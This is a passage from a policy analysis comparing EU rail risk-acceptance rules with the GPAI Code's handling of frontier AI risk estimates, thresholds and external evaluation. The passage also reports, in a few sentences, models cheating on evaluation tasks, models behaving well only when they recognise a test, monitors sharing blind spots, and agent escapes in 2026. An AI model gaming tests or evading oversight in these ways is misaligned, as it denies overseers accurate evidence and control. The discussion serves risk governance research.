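In seven of the nine cyber scenarios, the estimated risk was higher when attackers had the best AI available in 2025. It was higher still with a hypothetical AI model that could reliably solve all the test tasks. None of the four factors was the main driver throughout.

In the other two scenarios, espionage by a top-level state actor and ransomware against large firms, the estimated risk fell. Murray and colleagues give two reasons. The simulated experts expected the AI tools of the time to hinder skilled attackers, and they gave narrower ranges than those in the estimates without AI. A narrower range excludes the high values that pull up the mean, so part of the apparent fall came from how the simulated experts expressed their uncertainty.

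For the ransomware scenario, the team could compare simulated experts with human ones. The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their quantity estimates were often lower, by up to 70%. The increase in total risk estimated by the human experts could be more than ten times that estimated by the simulated experts. Murray and colleagues call their results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

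An earlier pilot, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), covered a single step, creating working malware. Experts put the chance of success at 25% without a language model and at 30–35% with the models of the time. For a future model that solved all of Cybench, they estimated 40–65%, and they disagreed widely.

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) models one narrow scenario, in which an individual or very small group engineers a virus and starts an epidemic. It estimates how many people could make such a virus, how many of them the authorities would stop, how many would try, how often an attack would cause an epidemic, and how many people would die. The estimates draw on case studies, interviews, comparisons with other fields and a forecasting survey.

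Righetti then supposed that future AI could coach people through laboratory work and attack planning. For the laboratory work, he assumed that a randomised trial would show the AI enabling an additional 10% of science and engineering graduates to synthesise an influenza-type virus. In his model, this would increase the number of people able to carry out such an attack from about 89,000 to 981,000. Six subject experts and five superforecasters (people with a strong forecasting record) made their own estimates.

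A larger survey, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, covered 46 experts and 22 forecasters. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the question concerned any human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, so its scope differs from Righetti's. The table gives the annual probabilities, with 90% ranges where the sources state them.

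| Source | Without the added AI capabilities | With them |
|---|---|---|
| Righetti | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15–13%) |
| Righetti's eleven reviewers, median | 0.1% (0.01–1%) | 0.6% (0.1–3.3%) |
| *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, median expert | 0.3% | 1.5% |

All three put the increase at between five and seven times, but the results are not fully independent, because the Forecasting Research Institute also helped to run Righetti's survey. The absolute level of risk is much less certain. The top of Righetti's range with the AI capabilities is about 85 times the bottom, and his central estimate of 1.0% lies inside his range for a world without them.

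The estimates by Righetti and by Murray and colleagues leave out the safeguards a developer would add. Righetti assumes no further measures, and Murray and colleagues assume that attackers can get round a model's refusals, because recent attackers have done so. The rail rules require an explicit estimate to take existing safety measures into account. A developer that wanted its estimate to reflect its filters would have to add a factor for how often they fail against a determined user.

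### What the GPAI Code accepts

Under Measure 3.4 of the GPAI Code's safety chapter, in the Future of Life Institute's copy, a signatory may express its estimate of a systemic risk as a risk score, a matrix or a probability distribution, or in another adequate form. The estimate may be quantitative, semi-quantitative or qualitative.

The drafters' examples cover a wide range of formats. A signatory may give a single word, such as "moderate" or "critical", a pair of ratings, such as an unlikely probability with a high impact, or a percentage range with a range of damage in euros. A company that rated its model's weapons risk as "moderate" would have used an accepted format, and so would one that published a simulation like Righetti's.

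The Code's "at least state-of-the-art" requirement applies here too. It could rule out a rating that is not based on any analysis, but Jackson and colleagues find no consensus on what the state of the art in AI risk modelling is. An assessor would therefore have little basis for objecting if a company chose a weak method.

The estimate may also have limited influence on the company's decision. Under Measure 4.1, a signatory must define its systemic risk tiers by what a model can do, and may add risk estimates. In rail, by contrast, the proposer must compare the estimated risk with a criterion.

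### How four small errors become a large one

When an analyst multiplies uncertain factors, the errors multiply too. The following example uses invented numbers. Suppose a developer estimates the risk that people use its model to make a biological weapon:

| Factor | Best estimate | If the true value is twice as high |
|---|---|---|
| People who try in a year | 10 | 20 |
| Share who get real help past the filters | 10% | 20% |
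| Share of those who carry out an attack | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Deaths per attack | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Expected deaths per year | 10 | 160 |

An error of a factor of two in each of the four estimates can make the result wrong by a factor of 2⁴, or 16. If all four true values were half the estimates, the true result would be 0.625 deaths a year.

Errors often cancel. If each of the four estimates were equally likely to be twice or half the true value, independently of the others, the errors would cancel exactly in three cases out of eight. The result would be wrong by a factor of four in half of the cases, and all four errors would point the same way in only one case out of eight.

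But the errors in these risk models are probably not independent. One group of experts usually estimates all the factors, often from the same test scores. If the testers failed to bring out the AI model's full abilities, the estimate of every factor that depends on those abilities will be too low. In the cyber study, for example, if the simulated experts' estimates had been 70% below the human experts' on all three quantities (attackers, attempts and damage), their total would have been 0.3³, or under 3%, of the human figure, even if both groups had given the same probabilities.

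The rail rules require an explicit risk estimate to be accurate enough that minor changes in its input assumptions do not lead to significantly different safety requirements. An error of a factor of two in each input looks minor beside the disagreement among the experts, but together these errors can put the estimate off by a factor of sixteen, which exceeds the factor of ten that Jovicic's guide tolerates.

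How close the estimate is to the limit also affects whether an error would change the requirements. If the limit in the example were 50 deaths a year, the developer's estimate of 10 would pass. Doubling two of the factors would give 40, which still passes, but doubling three would give 80, and the developer would need another safeguard. An assessor would therefore have good reason to reject the estimate. If the limit were 1,000 deaths a year, even the sixteenfold error would give only 160, and the requirements would stay the same.

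### Two measurements from 2026

More testing can narrow some of the ranges, but two measurements from 2026 show how much uncertainty may remain in a single input.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in working time for a skilled person, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR's result was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the attempts in which the model cheated. The scoring choice alone changed the result by a factor of at least 23. METR does not regard the figures as robust.

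A risk modeller would have to choose between the 11.3-hour and 71-hour estimates. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has built a simulated attack on a company network that it estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. A task of that length would usually be beyond the model if the lower estimate is right, but well within its reach if the higher one is. The comparison is rough because METR uses different tasks. Counting cheating as failure lowers the estimate of what the model can do, but a model that cheats when it can't solve a task gives more reason to worry about loss of control.

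The other measurement comes from a randomised trial of novices in a laboratory, which used AI models from mid-2025. Novices with AI help were about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task as those without it. The uncertainty interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models may have greatly increased the novices' chance of success or reduced it.

A trial is much better evidence than a quiz, and Righetti based his threshold on this kind of evidence. But the trial's result is difficult to put into his model. Under his assumptions, AI coaching raises the share of graduates who could make the virus from 1% to 11%, an elevenfold increase for the whole procedure. If the trial's ratio applied equally to every step, that increase would take about seven steps at a ratio of 1.4, and between two and three at 2.62. At 0.74, AI would make success less likely with any number of steps. The trial therefore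 neither confirms Righetti's scenario nor rules it out.

Such results also go out of date quickly. Murray and colleagues based their "state of the art" on models that solved 55% of the tasks in Cybench and 12.5% of those in BountyBench. AISI reports that no model could complete its expert-level hacking tasks before April 2025, and that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview now succeeds at 73% of them. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, AISI estimated in November 2025 that cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, then shortened this to 4.7 months in February 2026. Newer models then exceeded that trend. A developer that relied on a year-old estimate would be using results from much less capable models.

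### Why loss of control is harder

Cyber modellers can start from attacks that already happen, but loss of control has no comparable accident record. The escapes of 2026 come closest, but it is hard to turn them into a rate. An analyst could count the attack on Hugging Face as more than 700 failures, one for each agent, or as one failure, because the agents came from the same developer and acted in the same episode. The analyst would also need to know how many times similar agents could have escaped but did not.

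Tests are also less informative here, because a model that recognises a test may behave well only during the test. A developer could then run ten times as many tests and learn nothing about how the model behaves in use. Misuse tests have a similar weakness if the model holds back its abilities, but testers can at least compare its answers with what a human expert knows.

Such behaviour would also be a systematic failure, with the same weakness in every copy of the model, so extra barriers may add little protection. Suppose a developer uses one copy of a model to watch another, and each misses a dangerous action once in a hundred times. Both would miss it only once in ten thousand times if their mistakes were independent, but still once in a hundred if they share the same blind spot.

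Rail deals with systematic software failures mainly through strict development processes, without calculating a failure rate. If a developer estimated a 1% chance that its model has hidden goals, the figure would express the developer's uncertainty about something that is true of every copy of the model or of none. It would not mean that the model pursues those goals in 1% of conversations.

Experts disagree about how large such a doubt should be. Language models' estimates seem to vary much less, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026). The mean estimate was 10.2%, with the middle 90% of models between 3.5% and 15.8%. Loss of control was the main cause given in 88% of answers. But agreement among models trained on similar texts is weak evidence, and the typical estimate rose from 7.0% for the cheapest models to 13.2% for the most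 expensive. A developer that used simulated experts for this hazard could get a narrow range that reflected little knowledge.

Some of the people who made the cyber estimates accept that the method does not carry over to loss of control. In a discussion under their post *Quantitative AI risk assessment* on the forum LessWrong, they wrote that they were taking a very different and more qualitative approach to that risk.

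### Deciding with a rough estimate

That post argues that imperfect numbers are still worth having, and cites nuclear power as an example. The 1975 reactor study drew heavy criticism, and the US regulator partly rejected its findings in 1979. But the study made its assumptions visible, so others could correct them. It also found that seemingly minor events contributed more to the risk than the large failures regulators had concentrated on. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island developed from such minor events.

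A critic in the same discussion would rather ask experts directly for the total risk. Attackers may rush into a method that proves profitable, and defenders may respond by spending more, so simply multiplying the factors can miss the largest effects. The authors conceded that they treat factors such as the number of attacks and the damage as independent, but replied that experts find narrow questions easier and may each imagine a different scenario when asked one broad question. They have not yet compared the two methods. Separate factors have a clear advantage for an independent assessor, who can check each one, but a direct estimate of the total would be a useful comparison.

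A very uncertain estimate can still settle some decisions. The footbridge manager had only a rough model of the risk. The manager built the stronger supports because they would be worthwhile if the model were off by a factor of two, and left out the impact wall because it would be worthwhile only if the model were off by a factor of ten.

A developer could reason in the same way. Righetti equates 12,000 additional deaths a year with about $100 billion, or roughly $8 million per death. Even at the bottom of his range, the scenario with AI coaching would cause about 1,200 deaths a year on average. A safeguard that prevented a tenth of those deaths would be worth about $1 billion a year. If it cost $100 million, the developer should adopt it, unless attackers could switch to another company's model.

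This works for adding a safeguard, but it does not help a developer show that it has done enough. That depends on the top of the range, which in Righetti's case is a 13% chance of an epidemic each year. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) called AI risk estimates "still highly unreliable" and recommended using them to inform decisions but not to determine them. The newer studies have made the reasoning much clearer, but their ranges still support that advice.

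An upper bound could avoid some of the difficulty. If the risk is below the limit even when the developer makes every assumption pessimistic, the accuracy of the central estimate does not matter. One such assumption is that attackers can always get past the filters. An upper bound suits a modest model that gives no useful help even when skilled testers try hard to get it. A frontier model can help with more of the steps in an attack, so the pessimistic result is likely to be above any reasonable limit. A bound also covers only the scenarios in the calculation. Murray and colleagues say that entirely new kinds of AI attack would need a different approach, and that their method may handle rare, extreme losses poorly.

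The developer may also estimate risk without numbers, because the rail rules allow qualitative estimates. Touzet and colleagues note that many organisations use categories instead. The UK's National Risk Register, for example, places threats as different as pandemics and cyber-attacks on one matrix of likelihood and impact. Categories avoid false precision when the data are weak, but they do not remove the uncertainty. If each category covered a factor of ten, Righetti's range of 0.15% to 13% would span three of them. A developer that reported only the middle one would hide the disagreement that the full range shows.

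For loss of control, a qualitative estimate is probably the best a developer can do now. Jackson and colleagues describe one structured method, which adapts the nuclear approach to AI. Assessors work through a list of a system's capabilities, knowledge and means of acting, trace how each could lead to harm, then assign a risk band and write down their assumptions. An assessment body could check whether the developer had evidence for each assumption, but it would have no experience to check the band against, so two competent teams might defend different bands for the same model.

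## Who decides how much estimated risk is acceptable?

Two teams that agreed on a model's risk band would still have to decide whether that band is low enough. A railway company must make this decision using a criterion set by law, but the developer of a frontier model writes its own, and outside evaluators have no public limit to compare the result with.

### The legal criterion in rail

Under point 2.5.2 of the regulation's annex, a proposer that estimates a risk explicitly must judge the result by criteria derived from or based on EU legislation or notified national rules. The European Commission defines these criteria as the terms of reference for deciding whether a risk is low enough to need no immediate further reduction. If the estimated risk doesn't meet the criteria, the proposer must add safety measures until it does.

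The criterion can be a duty rather than a number. The footbridge manager had to adopt any measure whose cost was not grossly disproportionate to its benefit, with no set limit on deaths. In some cases the law does give numbers, such as the design targets for technical functions. A Member State may demand a stricter target, through a notified national rule, only if it needs one to maintain its railway's existing level of safety. A proposer may use a looser target for a specific hazard only if it can demonstrate that the existing level of safety in that country will be maintained.

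The company keeps some discretion. For example, the regulation does not specify who sets the maximum share of the overall risk that all "broadly acceptable" risks together may make up. The design targets cover only individual functions, and the regulation forbids using them as overall targets for a Member State's whole railway. The CSM-RA therefore contains no figure for how many rail deaths a country should accept.

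### What the GPAI Code leaves to the developer

Measure 4.1 of the GPAI Code's safety chapter, in the Future of Life Institute's copy, gives the same task to the developer. For each systemic risk, a developer that has signed the Code defines its own tiers of model capability. It may add the model's tendencies, risk estimates or other suitable measures to these tiers. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier that the model has not reached. The developer may use a different kind of criterion only if tiers do not suit the risk and the risk is not one of the four that the Code names.

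The signatory then describes how it uses the tiers to decide whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable. It must add a safety margin because the model's abilities may improve after the assessment, the tests may have missed some of them, and users may find ways round the safeguards. If the risk is not acceptable, the signatory must not proceed until it has added safeguards and repeated the assessment. It may also have to restrict the model or withdraw it from the market.

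Finally, the signatory must justify how its tiers ensure that the risk is acceptable, but the Code does not define "acceptable". Its glossary describes acceptance criteria as those a signatory writes into its own framework to decide what is acceptable. A rail proposer making such a justification would have to cite a law outside its own documents.

The AI Office receives each company's framework and a report on each model that sets out the company's justification for accepting the risk, the margins and the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would fail. The company must also say whether governments or other outsiders influence its decision to proceed, although the Code does not require it to give them any influence. If the AI Office ever rejected a company's tiers as too lax, its reasons would in effect become a public criterion, but for now the only criteria in use are the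 companies' own.

### How a tier differs from a limit on risk

A tier might be defined as "the model can guide a biology graduate through the production of a known virus". Koessler and colleagues call this a capability threshold. What they call a risk threshold limits how likely a given harm may be, for example "the model may raise the yearly chance of an attack that kills 1,000 people by at most one in 10,000". They treat capability as an imperfect proxy for risk, because the danger also depends on how many people want to misuse the model, how able they are and how well society has prepared.

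If a developer first offers a model to fifty vetted laboratories and then to the public, the number of possible attackers rises enormously but the model's tier stays the same. The tier would also stay the same if every company that sells synthetic DNA began to screen its orders, even though the risk would fall. The advantage of a tier is that testers can check it. Their results are uncertain, but much less so than an estimate of how often attacks will happen.

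A developer can derive one from the other. Koessler and colleagues suggest that it first define a limit on risk, then model the steps from the capability to the harm, and finally work out at what level of capability the risk would exceed the limit. The invented weapons estimate from earlier shows how. Ten people try in a year, 10% of them get real help past the filters, and an attack kills 10,000 people. If the limit is 50 expected deaths a year, the risk reaches it when 0.5% of the people who get help carry out an attack:

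10 × 0.1 × 0.005 × 10,000 = 50

The developer would set its tier at the capability that makes a success rate of 0.5% plausible, and then look for a test that detects that capability. If the filters let through 20% of the people who try, the developer would have to lower the tier to match a success rate of 0.25%. A developer that starts with the capability skips this calculation. It can still choose a sensible tier, but it does not know how much risk the tier allows, and its tiers for weapons and for cyber-attacks may allow very different amounts.

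### Stated limits since 2024

In Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to set out thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. They left open whether to express the thresholds as capabilities, as estimates of risk or in some other way. Later that year, Koessler and colleagues recommended that companies define limits on risk, use them to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions. They considered regulators the most legitimate bodies to define the risk limits in the long run.

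The GPAI Code of July 2025 adopted the part about capabilities and made the risk estimates in the tiers optional. The companies have done little about the rest. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which a team at SaferAI first published in December 2025, scored the safety frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria. Meta scored 22% on the criteria for risk tolerance (the maximum risk a company is willing to accept), OpenAI scored 16%, xAI scored 13%, and the other nine scored below 10%.

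Meta did best because it lists the catastrophic outcomes it wants to prevent for each kind of risk, such as widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud. Google DeepMind refers to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining it. It sets no acceptance criteria for misalignment, the risk that the model itself pursues the wrong aims, explaining that its thresholds for that risk are still exploratory. None of the twelve companies states a tolerance that combines severity with probability or documents how it arrived at its tolerance. Almost none sought outside guidance or public input.

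The scores cover only published documents, so a company may have a stricter unpublished limit. The scoring also involves judgement, and SaferAI helped to write one of the frameworks, that of the Emirati company G42. Anthropic replaced its policy in February 2026, after the assessment closed. These reservations matter more for the ranking than for the missing probabilities, because anyone can look for those in the documents.

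Ziosi and colleagues found in 2026 that companies' thresholds still mostly capture the possibility of harm and leave out external factors that affect how likely it is. This makes safeguards harder to justify, because nobody has tied them to a concrete accident. They add that tiers fit some harms badly. For example, a performance test does not reveal a threat to fundamental rights. They list how to tie acceptance criteria to actual harms as an open problem and cite proposals to involve the public through panels.

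### The numbers on offer

A few AI companies have published figures for severity. The table lists those of xAI and OpenAI, as reported in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, alongside limits from regulated industries that Koessler and colleagues collected.

| Who set it | Harm | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| US aviation regulator | A failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing | At most one in a billion per flight hour |
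| UK nuclear regulator | Death of a member of the public | Unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant and year, broadly acceptable below one in a million |
| UK Health and Safety Commission, for transporting dangerous substances | An accident that kills 1,000 people | Unacceptable at one in 10,000 a year, acceptable at one in a million |
| Swiss environment office, for fixed installations and tunnels | An accident that kills 1,000 people | Unacceptable at one in a billion a year, acceptable at one in 100 billion |
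| xAI | More than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism | None stated |
| OpenAI | Death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | None stated |

The companies' figures define which harms count, but not what probability of such a harm is acceptable. A company that would accept a one-in-a-thousand chance and a company that would accept only one in a million could publish the same definition. The economic damage in OpenAI's definition is also more than a hundred times that in xAI's. Neither company documents how it chose its figure, so an outsider cannot tell which is better justified.

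Regulators disagree as well. The British and Swiss limits for 1,000 deaths differ by a factor of 100,000, although they apply to different activities. Most regulators appear to have copied limits from other industries or countries. US nuclear regulators compared their industry with coal, the competing way to generate electricity. Maritime regulators were more systematic. They calculated how much benefit aviation delivers per death and applied the same ratio to shipping. They measured benefit by company revenue, which would miss much of what AI might contribute, such as a scientific discovery that anyone can use.

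Koessler and colleagues think AI may need a systematic cost-benefit analysis of this kind, because no other industry offers comparable benefits. Ziosi and colleagues are more doubtful, citing an international standard on risk assessment to argue that cost-benefit analysis is poorly suited to safety-critical decisions when uncertainty is high and many harms are hard to price. A government that wanted to derive a limit for AI would therefore have no agreed method.

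The government could not avoid the difficulty by adopting an existing limit, because the result depends on which limit it adopts. In Righetti's central estimates, AI coaching raises the yearly chance of an engineered epidemic by 0.85 percentage points. The British limit for an accident that kills 1,000 people is 0.01% a year. The increase is 85 times that limit, and the epidemics in his model would typically kill far more than 1,000 people.

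Many regulators also limit any one person's yearly risk of death, commonly to one in a million. Righetti's scenario has 12,000 additional deaths a year, which is a risk of 1.5 in a million for each of the world's eight billion people. That is slightly above the limit and far below the level that the UK nuclear regulator calls unacceptable. The comparison is rough because the limits apply to particular plants or activities, while Righetti's figure covers the whole world and no specific model. Still, the scenario would come close to meeting a limit on individual risk, though it clearly exceeds a limit on mass casualties.

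Righetti estimates the risk without AI coaching at 0.15%, which is already above the British limit. A limit on the total risk would therefore fail every model, even a harmless one, so the limit would have to apply to the increase that AI causes. Koessler and colleagues usually prefer this approach for dangers that existed before AI, and want the increase measured in absolute terms. They point out that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

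Someone also has to decide what a single limit covers. The US once had separate limits for three dangers of a rocket launch, each of 30 in a million, and later replaced them with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three. The total hardly changed, but keeping the old figure for the combined risk would have made the rule three times as strict. With AI, someone has to decide whether a limit applies to each company or to all of them together. The GPAI Code's safety chapter was written on the assumption that 5 to 15 developers would fall under its rules. If each of 15 developers could add 0.01 percentage points to the yearly chance of an epidemic, together they could add 0.15 points, doubling the chance Righetti estimates for a world without AI coaching.

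The period that the limit covers also matters. A limit on harm within 12 months would fit the business calendar, but developing a biological weapon may take several years, so the limit might not cover an attack that began with this year's model.

### Who checks the company's judgement

Neither the rail rules nor the GPAI Code lets a company rely entirely on its own claims. In rail, the assessment body must meet an international standard for inspection bodies (ISO/IEC 17020) and show competence in risk management, in the parts of the railway that the change affects, and in auditing management systems. The national body that accredits or recognises it can suspend or withdraw its status. Some forms of recognition last at most five years.

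The GPAI Code requires independent external evaluators to test a model for each systemic risk unless the model counts as similarly safe or safer. A signatory may also go ahead without them if it searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified, but it must then allow for the additional uncertainty.

| | Assessment body in rail | External evaluators under the GPAI Code |
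|---|---|---|
| Who chooses them | The proposer, unless legislation designates one | The signatory |
| Can they belong to the company? | Yes, if they meet the independence criteria | No, and they may not depend on it financially |
| Who vouches for their competence | An accreditation or recognition body | The signatory, which explains its choice to the AI Office |
| What they examine | The whole risk management process and its results | The model's abilities and tendencies, and how well its safeguards work |
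| If the company disagrees | It must justify and document the disagreement | It must describe whether and how their input informed its decision |
| If nobody suitable is available | The proposer lacks the report it needs for its declaration | The signatory may proceed |

The Code is stricter than the rail rules on independence, because a rail company may use its own accredited department as the assessment body. The Code also does more to make findings public. Rail's assessment body sends its report to the proposer. Under the Code, signatories may not retaliate over what outside evaluators publish after a model's release, and their disclosure rules may normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days.

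The rail system is stronger on almost everything else. Nobody accredits the Code's evaluators, and they test the model without reviewing how the company reached its decision. In both systems the company can overrule the outside assessor, but only the rail proposer has to justify each disagreement.

Who sets the criterion also affects what an outsider can object to. A rail assessor can cite the law if a proposer uses too lenient a limit. An evaluator of an AI model can report that it has reached a company's tier, but has no public standard for arguing that the tier was too high.

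In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators embedded in AI companies. Anthropic committed to this in September 2026, and Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged to do the same. An Associated Press report that month described an accord between the White House and leading technology companies that provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and not legally enforceable.

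Embedded evaluators could watch a company set its tiers or overrule a warning, which would bring them closer to the role of a rail assessor. That would be an advance, since seven of the twelve companies in the SaferAI study scored zero even for internal audit, and none promised not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings. But if auditors only check whether a company follows its own framework, a company whose framework allows too much risk can pass the audit and still take that risk.

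California's SB-53 has the same weakness. The law requires large developers to publish their frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a developer's own framework. What counts as a violation is unclear, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. A vague framework is harder to violate than a precise one, so a developer has a reason not to state a number.

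### Should governments set a number now?

Every release involves accepting some risk, and at present the company decides how much. The people who would suffer from an engineered epidemic have no say and cannot find out what chance of one the company considered tolerable. Koessler and colleagues regard regulators as more legitimate decision-makers mainly for this reason. They also argue that fixing a limit in advance makes it harder to find reasons afterwards to accept the result. Such a limit could put the risks from weapons and cyber-attacks on the same scale, and developers would still be free to choose their safeguards. People will disagree about how to value lives and scientific benefits, so the discussion needs to begin well before anyone depends on its outcome.

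The main objection to a government limit is the quality of the estimates. If a government chose any limit within Righetti's range for a world with AI coaching, 0.15% to 13% a year, his estimate could not show whether the risk was above or below it. A developer would then be under pressure to produce a low estimate, and would have plenty of room to do so by choosing particular experts and assumptions.

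Regulators could make their own estimates or have separate assessors estimate each step of an attack. Both options need staff, and the AI Office has only a few dozen evaluators. But governments have intelligence about attackers that companies lack. Neither regulators nor companies can make a good estimate without the other's information.

Another objection is that a general-purpose model has more consequences than anyone can foresee, and its developer should not be responsible for all of them. Koessler and colleagues accept this and would apply the limit only to certain effects. They think the case for a limit is strongest for single events that cause large-scale harm and for which no company further down the chain could take responsibility. The weapons hazard fits this description well. Loss of control fits it too, but analysts cannot reliably estimate its probability, so they would have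 no reliable figure to compare with a numerical limit.

Much of the disagreement depends on what happens when an estimate exceeds the limit. If the developer may not release the model, the estimate has to be reliable, and today's estimates are not. Koessler and colleagues suggest milder consequences, such as requiring the developer to inform the board or the regulator, or to run more tests, possibly with outside evaluators. A wrong estimate would then cause some delay and expense but would not determine whether the model is released.

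Rail offers some support for this order of steps. The CSM-RA requires the criterion to have a public source but accepts criteria without numbers. It sets numerical design targets only for failures of certain technical functions. Governments could define now which harms a limit covers and whether it applies to a model, a company or the whole industry. For the weapons hazard, they could also publish a provisional figure and require each developer to show how its tiers would keep the risk below it. The developers' answers would be uncertain, but an assessor could compare them, which is impossible while each company defines acceptable risk for itself.

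## Has rail accepted machine learning by any of the three routes?

Railways use machine learning, in which software derives its behaviour from example data, for maintenance, traffic planning and customer service. They do not appear to use it yet for any function on which lives directly depend. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues, 2026), written by employees of the train maker Alstom, states that the sector currently applies AI only where safety is not critical. Rail already has the accredited assessors and public criteria that frontier AI lacks, so something else must be keeping machine learning out of safety-critical functions.

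### Detecting obstacles on an open line

The most studied case is a system that would watch the track ahead in place of the driver and sound the horn or brake if something is in the way. Driverless metros have run without machine learning since the 1980s because barriers keep people and objects off their tracks. On an ordinary main line, a tree can fall onto the track or a car can get stuck on a level crossing, so a driverless train needs cameras and software that recognise obstacles. Nobody can write explicit rules for everything that might lie on a track, so engineers train neural networks on images.

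Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, define the hazard as the detector reporting "no obstacle" to the train's control system when an obstacle is present. A team can also list the conditions the detector will operate in, such as speed, light and weather, which are known as its operational design domain. Since May 2025 a German specification, DIN DKE SPEC 99004, has set out how to define this domain for rail.

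The definition leaves open what the obstacle might look like. Gleirscher and colleagues accept that the possible variety is infinite. *Towards a safe MLOps Process for the Continuous Development and Safety Assurance* (2023) described safety assurance for driverless trains on unrestricted track as "still unsolved in general".

### Rail software standards

European rail standards sort safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SIL 1 to SIL 4). Higher levels require lower failure rates and stricter development methods. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by specialists from aviation, rail and the car industry, reports that the software standard EN 50128 accepted AI for tasks such as predicting faults, but only at SIL 0, which carries no safety requirement.

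Its successor, EN 50716, is no more favourable. It marks AI and machine learning "NR", not recommended, at every level from SIL 1 to SIL 4, according to the table quoted in *Partnerspezifischer Schlussbericht* (Röhrig, 2025), a report from the inspection company TÜV Rheinland. An annex explains that there is still no generally recognised practice for verifying and validating such software.

The code-of-practice route therefore fails even though a widely recognised code exists, because that code lists machine learning as "not recommended". This is weaker than a ban, and a developer may still use machine learning if it gives a justification specific to the application. According to Röhrig, the developer would also have to explain why it had skipped many other activities and documents that the standard requires. It could borrow measures from newer documents on AI and functional safety, including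 one for road vehicles, but no ready-made package of measures corresponds to a given SIL. The developer therefore has to prove each time that its measures are effective enough, which is work a code is supposed to save.

The older standards fit machine learning badly because they assume that people write the instructions. Testers of conventional software can trace each part of a program to a requirement and measure how much of the code their tests have run. Testing a neural network on a single image can run all of its code but show almost nothing about how it will treat the next image. Delseny and colleagues propose eight properties that a certifiable system should have, including "specifiability", the extent to which a list of requirements can describe the system correctly and completely. An obstacle detector does badly on this because nobody can list every obstacle.

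Lefebvre Renard and colleagues find that rail still lacks clear and exhaustive requirements and a certification framework. They recommend work on robustness, explainability and operational design domains, and consider many methods from other industries ready to use. They are more cautious about explainability. Common techniques highlight the parts of an image that seem to have influenced a network, but they only approximate the network's reasoning and can mislead. They write that the only safe option for now is a model that engineers can understand by design, such as a decision tree. This is a serious restriction because such models are poor at recognising objects in images.

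Only the rules for software components have this gap. Röhrig concludes that the CSM-RA and the system-level standards EN 50126 and EN 50129 apply unchanged to a train that contains machine learning.

### The train driver as a reference system

A proposer could instead compare the detector with the person it replaces. Tagiew and Balaji (2025) argue in *Measuring Train Driver Performance as Key to Approval of Driverless Trains* that the CSM-RA allows this. They work at the German Centre for Rail Traffic Research, which belongs to the Federal Railway Authority, but the article is not an official statement.

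Their argument relies on a reference system needing only "similar" functions and interfaces, so the detector does not have to copy everything in a driver's mind. Its output resembles the driver's, and they report a consensus that an ordinary colour camera is similar enough to the human eye. The proposer could then compare the detector and the driver function by function. If the detector's sensors were too different from an eye, the proposer would have to show at least equal safety by another route, and would still need to know how well drivers perform.

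Few measurements of this exist. The table gives some of those that Tagiew and Balaji collected from earlier work.

| What the driver had to notice | Distance at detection | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Person in a safety jacket | 400 m (median) | German field experiments |
| Passenger car | 300 m (median) | German field experiments |
| Person without a safety jacket | 240 m (median) | German field experiments |
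| Person or car at night | Under 60 m | German field experiments |
| Child-sized target in good visibility | 186 m (mean), range 106–320 m | Russian field experiments |
| Fallen rock, at 20–120 km/h | 30 m (median), range 7–100 m | Japanese accident statistics |

A train that brakes at one metre per second squared needs about 390 metres to stop from 100 km/h and about 990 metres from 160 km/h, even if the driver reacts instantly. At those speeds, a driver who notices a person at 240 metres can sound the horn and slow down but cannot stop in time. Tagiew and Balaji cite an analysis of accidents in an unnamed European region between 2022 and 2024, in which drivers avoided an estimated 28% of collisions in good visibility (confidence interval 16% to 40%) and about 12% across all conditions.

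To get better data, the research centre funded simulator studies at the Technical University of Berlin and the German Aerospace Center. Forty-three qualified drivers had to sound the horn when they saw a cube on or beside the track. The experimenters varied the speed (40, 100 or 160 km/h), the cube's size (90 or 180 centimetres), its contrast with the background and the type of train protection system. The cleaned, published dataset contains the reaction time and distance to the cube for 711 reactions.

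Neither the project report nor the cleaned data include the number of cubes the drivers failed to notice, which is the figure that matters most for the hazard. Tagiew and Balaji suggest deriving it from the raw data or from new experiments. The samples are also small, with 15 to 25 reactions for each combination of conditions. Even if 25 out of 25 drivers saw the cube, the true miss rate could be as high as 11%, at 95% confidence.

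The drivers probably also did better in the simulator than they would on a real train, because they knew that cubes would appear. In one study they met eight in about half an hour, whereas a real driver may go for weeks without meeting an obstacle. This makes the comparison conservative, since the detector would have to match unusually alert people. But the same cube looked nearly twice as large in one simulator as in the other, so researchers cannot simply pool the results.

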